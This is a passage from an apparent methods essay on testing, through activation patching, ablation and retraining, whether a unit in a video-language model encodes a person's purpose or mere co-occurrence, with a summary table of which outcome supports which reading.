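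When Prakash and colleagues copied activations from the matched story into the original after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases they tested. By that stage, the activations contain the drink itself. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories and doesn't appear in the matched one. The researchers had predicted this. In their account, the model first works out where in the story the answer is and only later looks up the drink, a process they call a lookback. The answer in the matched story is the first drink, so the copied activations point the model to the first drink in the original story, which is beer.

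Copying the answer "tea" couldn't have produced "beer", so the result shows much more about what the activations contain than swapping answers would. The nut experiment could use the same idea. Suppose the woman cracks a walnut to eat it, and a man in another clip slices an apple to demonstrate the slicer. The model should predict that she will put the kernel in her mouth and that he will hold up the slicer for his audience. If a unit encodes the purpose, copying its activity from his clip into hers should make the model predict that she will hold up the nutcracker. If the model predicts an apple or a slicer instead, the unit carried over something else from his scene.

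Patching can also miss information the model uses. Prakash and colleagues tested a model on stories in which a sentence states whether one character can see the other. They copied activations from a story where the character could see the other to a story where the character couldn't, aiming to change the answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Copying the activations at that sentence worked only in layers 10 to 23, and copying them at the question and answer worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, neither was enough alone, but copying at both places worked. The researchers think this is because the model keeps two copies of the information and compares them. If researchers patched the nut unit only while the woman squeezes the nutcracker, a copy elsewhere could still reflect her old purpose and cancel the effect.

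The study is a precedent for the method more than for the nut unit, because the team copied all of a position's activations, or a subspace of them, rather than a single unit. The stories also state everything explicitly, and the team used only cases the model answered correctly. When the question is about Carla's own container, the same pointers would work if the question were simply what the container holds, so they may not be specific to beliefs.

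### What has to change for video

Each drink in a story is a word with its own position, but the relevant information in an image or video is spread over many positions. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested nine VLMs on pairs of pictures, such as a blue banana and a yellow one. They copied activations from the yellow banana's run into the blue banana's run. Copying them only at the last position changed the answer from "blue" to "yellow" in at most 1 percent of cases. Copying them at every position did so in 60 to 84 percent of cases, depending on the model.

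The higher figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because replacing a whole layer makes the rest of the run almost identical to the run on the yellow banana. The results for separate positions are more informative. Copying only the image positions had nearly the full effect in seven of the nine models, while copying only the text positions had almost none. Researchers should therefore patch the nut unit at the positions that hold the video and sound, but leave out the card and the lamp, since copying those would be much like showing the model the other opening.

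This plan assumes that the model's activations at the cracking frames carry information about the woman's purpose, which may not be true. *CircuitProbe* (2025) decoded words from the activations of video language models as they processed footage of someone standing up. Words for sitting gave way only gradually to words for standing after the person began to rise, which suggests that the models represent each moment more than the change between moments. A model like this might not connect the lamp with the cracking until it processes a question about the woman's purpose, so researchers should also patch the unit at the positions of the question.

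Video models keep some record of order. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) found markers for time in a video model, and steering with later ones moved its answers towards "after". For objects in a picture, *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) reports that VLMs use location to keep track of which features belong together. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces this information mainly to the vision encoder. Location could work like the order of drinks in the stories. If two people are in view, a patch might transfer "the person on the left" instead of that person's purpose. Swapping their places in half of the clips would show whether it does.

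Researchers also need a suitable second input. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds noise to all of the visual input until the model's accuracy falls to chance. Noise is useful for finding where a model processes pictures, but it removes the walnut along with the purpose. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) changes the meaning of either the picture or the text and leaves the other alone, which is more suitable here. *V-SEAM* (2025) edits objects, attributes or relations within a picture. This would be a good way to add or remove food, but no part of a picture contains only a purpose.

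It may be easiest to keep the video the same and state the purpose in the prompt. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) similarly uses one picture, two prompts and patches in both directions to study conflicts between visual input and prior knowledge in VLMs. For the nut unit, one patch should change "eat" to "demonstrate" and the other should do the reverse. But the prompts contain different words, so a unit that only detects the word "eat" would also pass this test.

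The code also has to suit the model. *Dual-Pathway Circuits* explains that some VLMs place image features in the same sequence as the words, while Llama-3.2-Vision passes them in through separate attention layers. The same patch therefore has to go in at different places.

### How interventions can mislead

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things. If unit B responds to both the intention to eat and red objects, copying its activity could change the model's answers about a tablecloth as well as the woman's purpose. Researchers should therefore ask the model about the rest of the scene after each patch, and test the unit on a broad sample of clips that have nothing to do with food.

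A purpose may also be spread over many units, so none has much effect alone. In the robot model π0.5, for example, Grant and colleagues identified the goal from a group of 20 dimensions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders* (2026) reports that, in networks that turn brain recordings into speech, patching any single neuron between kinds of speech, such as spoken and mimed, changed output quality by only about 0.0001 on a correlation scale. Patching small groups of neurons had a clear effect for mimed and imagined speech, and adding more neurons then made the output worse. If unit B fails the patching test, researchers should therefore try groups of units before concluding that the model doesn't use the purpose.

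Ablation can also fail because setting a unit to zero might itself damage the model's answer. Unit B's averages in the example range from 2 to 8, so it may rarely or never be zero in these clips. Zero has no special meaning for a model, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favors using the unit's average or its value on another input, because both keep the model closer to its usual state. Both also remove only information that varies between inputs. In an eating clip with food in view, researchers could lower unit B from 8 to 3, its average in the matching demonstration. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead uses a constant chosen to do the least damage to the model's performance.

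Setting one unit to a realistic value can still create an unrealistic combination of activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations of two units always lie within a circle of radius r. One input gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Copying the first unit's value from the first input into the second gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre, about 41 percent farther than the circle allows. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But it can activate a pathway that the model never uses with ordinary inputs, and the model may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

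Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen when researchers patch a direction that combines several units. Their smallest example has three hidden units and simply returns its input:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and y = 2h₂ + h₃.

Only the third unit carries the signal to the output. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is zero for every input. Suppose researchers patch an input of 1, with hidden values (1, 0, 1), from an input of 5, with hidden values (5, 0, 5), along the direction that weights the first two units equally. This splits the difference of 4 in the first unit equally between the first two units, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if they had patched the third unit, even though they left it unchanged.

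The same thing happened in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Makelov and colleagues used sentences in which John gives something to Mary, and patched between versions that mention the two names in a different order. Patching an entire feed-forward layer raised the model's preference for the right name by 8 percent, but patching one direction in that layer reduced it by 46.7 percent. When the researchers removed the part of this direction that can't affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5 percent. For a direction elsewhere in the model, the same removal only lowered the reduction from 140.7 to 127.5 percent. Any direction for the woman's purpose should also keep most of its effect after this removal.

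Researchers disagree about how common such illusions are. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they knew which patches succeeded through them. Measuring the distance from a patched activation to its nearest natural neighbours didn't identify these patches. In a task about "he" and "she", this measure scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. A better test restricts later units to the range they have on ordinary inputs and checks whether the patch still has its effect. It scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed single units out of their range, but often did much worse when only the combination of values was unusual.

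In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful patches depended on units outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent for one task when the researchers searched for a direction at the last position but excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The danger seems greatest when researchers let an algorithm search for any direction that produces the answer they want. The nut experiment should choose the unit or direction before patching begins.

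Interventions can also miss real effects. Makelov and colleagues cite work in which other parts of a language model compensated when researchers switched a component off. So if switching off a unit changes nothing, that doesn't prove the unit normally has no effect.

### Breaking the correlation in training

The last step tests where the unit's responses come from. Researchers would train one copy of the model on data in which food appears in 90 percent of eating clips and 10 percent of demonstrations, and another on data in which food appears in half of each. Both datasets should contain the same number of eating clips, demonstrations and clips with food, so that only the correlation between food and eating differs.

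If unit A responds to the words "to eat the nut" because food and eating went together in training, its counterpart in the second copy should respond to food but much less to those words. Unit B's counterpart should still respond to both the words and the woman's purpose. The second copy might represent purposes better, because food is no longer a useful shortcut. In that case, the first copy's failure would be a result of training on ordinary data rather than a limit of the architecture.

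Unit 2019 in one copy may be unrelated to unit 2019 in the other. To compare corresponding units, researchers could start both copies from the same partly trained model or match units by their responses to the clips from the selection stage. Training several pairs of copies with different random starting weights would show how much the results vary by chance.

Removing one correlation may not be enough. When Qu and Xie trained CLIP on edited photographs, the benefit didn't carry over to their synthetic images. The second copy could likewise switch from relying on food to relying on plates, so researchers should repeat the whole crossed test on it.

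### Which outcome supports which reading

| Outcome | Reading it supports |
|---|---|
| The purpose has a large effect in every setting and with sight, sound and words; patching gives the predicted new combination; the effect survives retraining | Goal reading, for the intention to eat |
| The unit responds to any attempt to open the nut, including failed ones, but not to accidents; the further purpose has no effect | Goal reading, for the immediate goal only |
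| The unit responds whenever a nut breaks, including by accident | Neither: it tracks an outcome |
| Food has a large effect and the purpose has little or none | Co-occurrence reading |
| The purpose has an effect only when food is also in view | Mostly the co-occurrence reading: the unit probably tracks a familiar scene |
| The effect of the purpose disappears when PMI and raw counts are matched | Co-occurrence reading |
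| The purpose and the food both have clear effects in every setting | Mixed: the unit carries information about both |
| The purpose has an effect with words but not with sight or sound | Mixed: it may represent a stated purpose, but not one shared across modalities |
| The purpose has a clear effect, but patching and ablation change nothing | Undecided: the model may ignore the unit, or other units may compensate |
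| Patching transfers the other clip's objects or its exact answer | Neither: the unit carries part of the scene or the answer |
| No single unit passes, but a small group does | Goal reading for the group, but not for a single unit |
| The unit stops responding to "to eat the nut" in the retrained copy but still responds to food | Co-occurrence reading |
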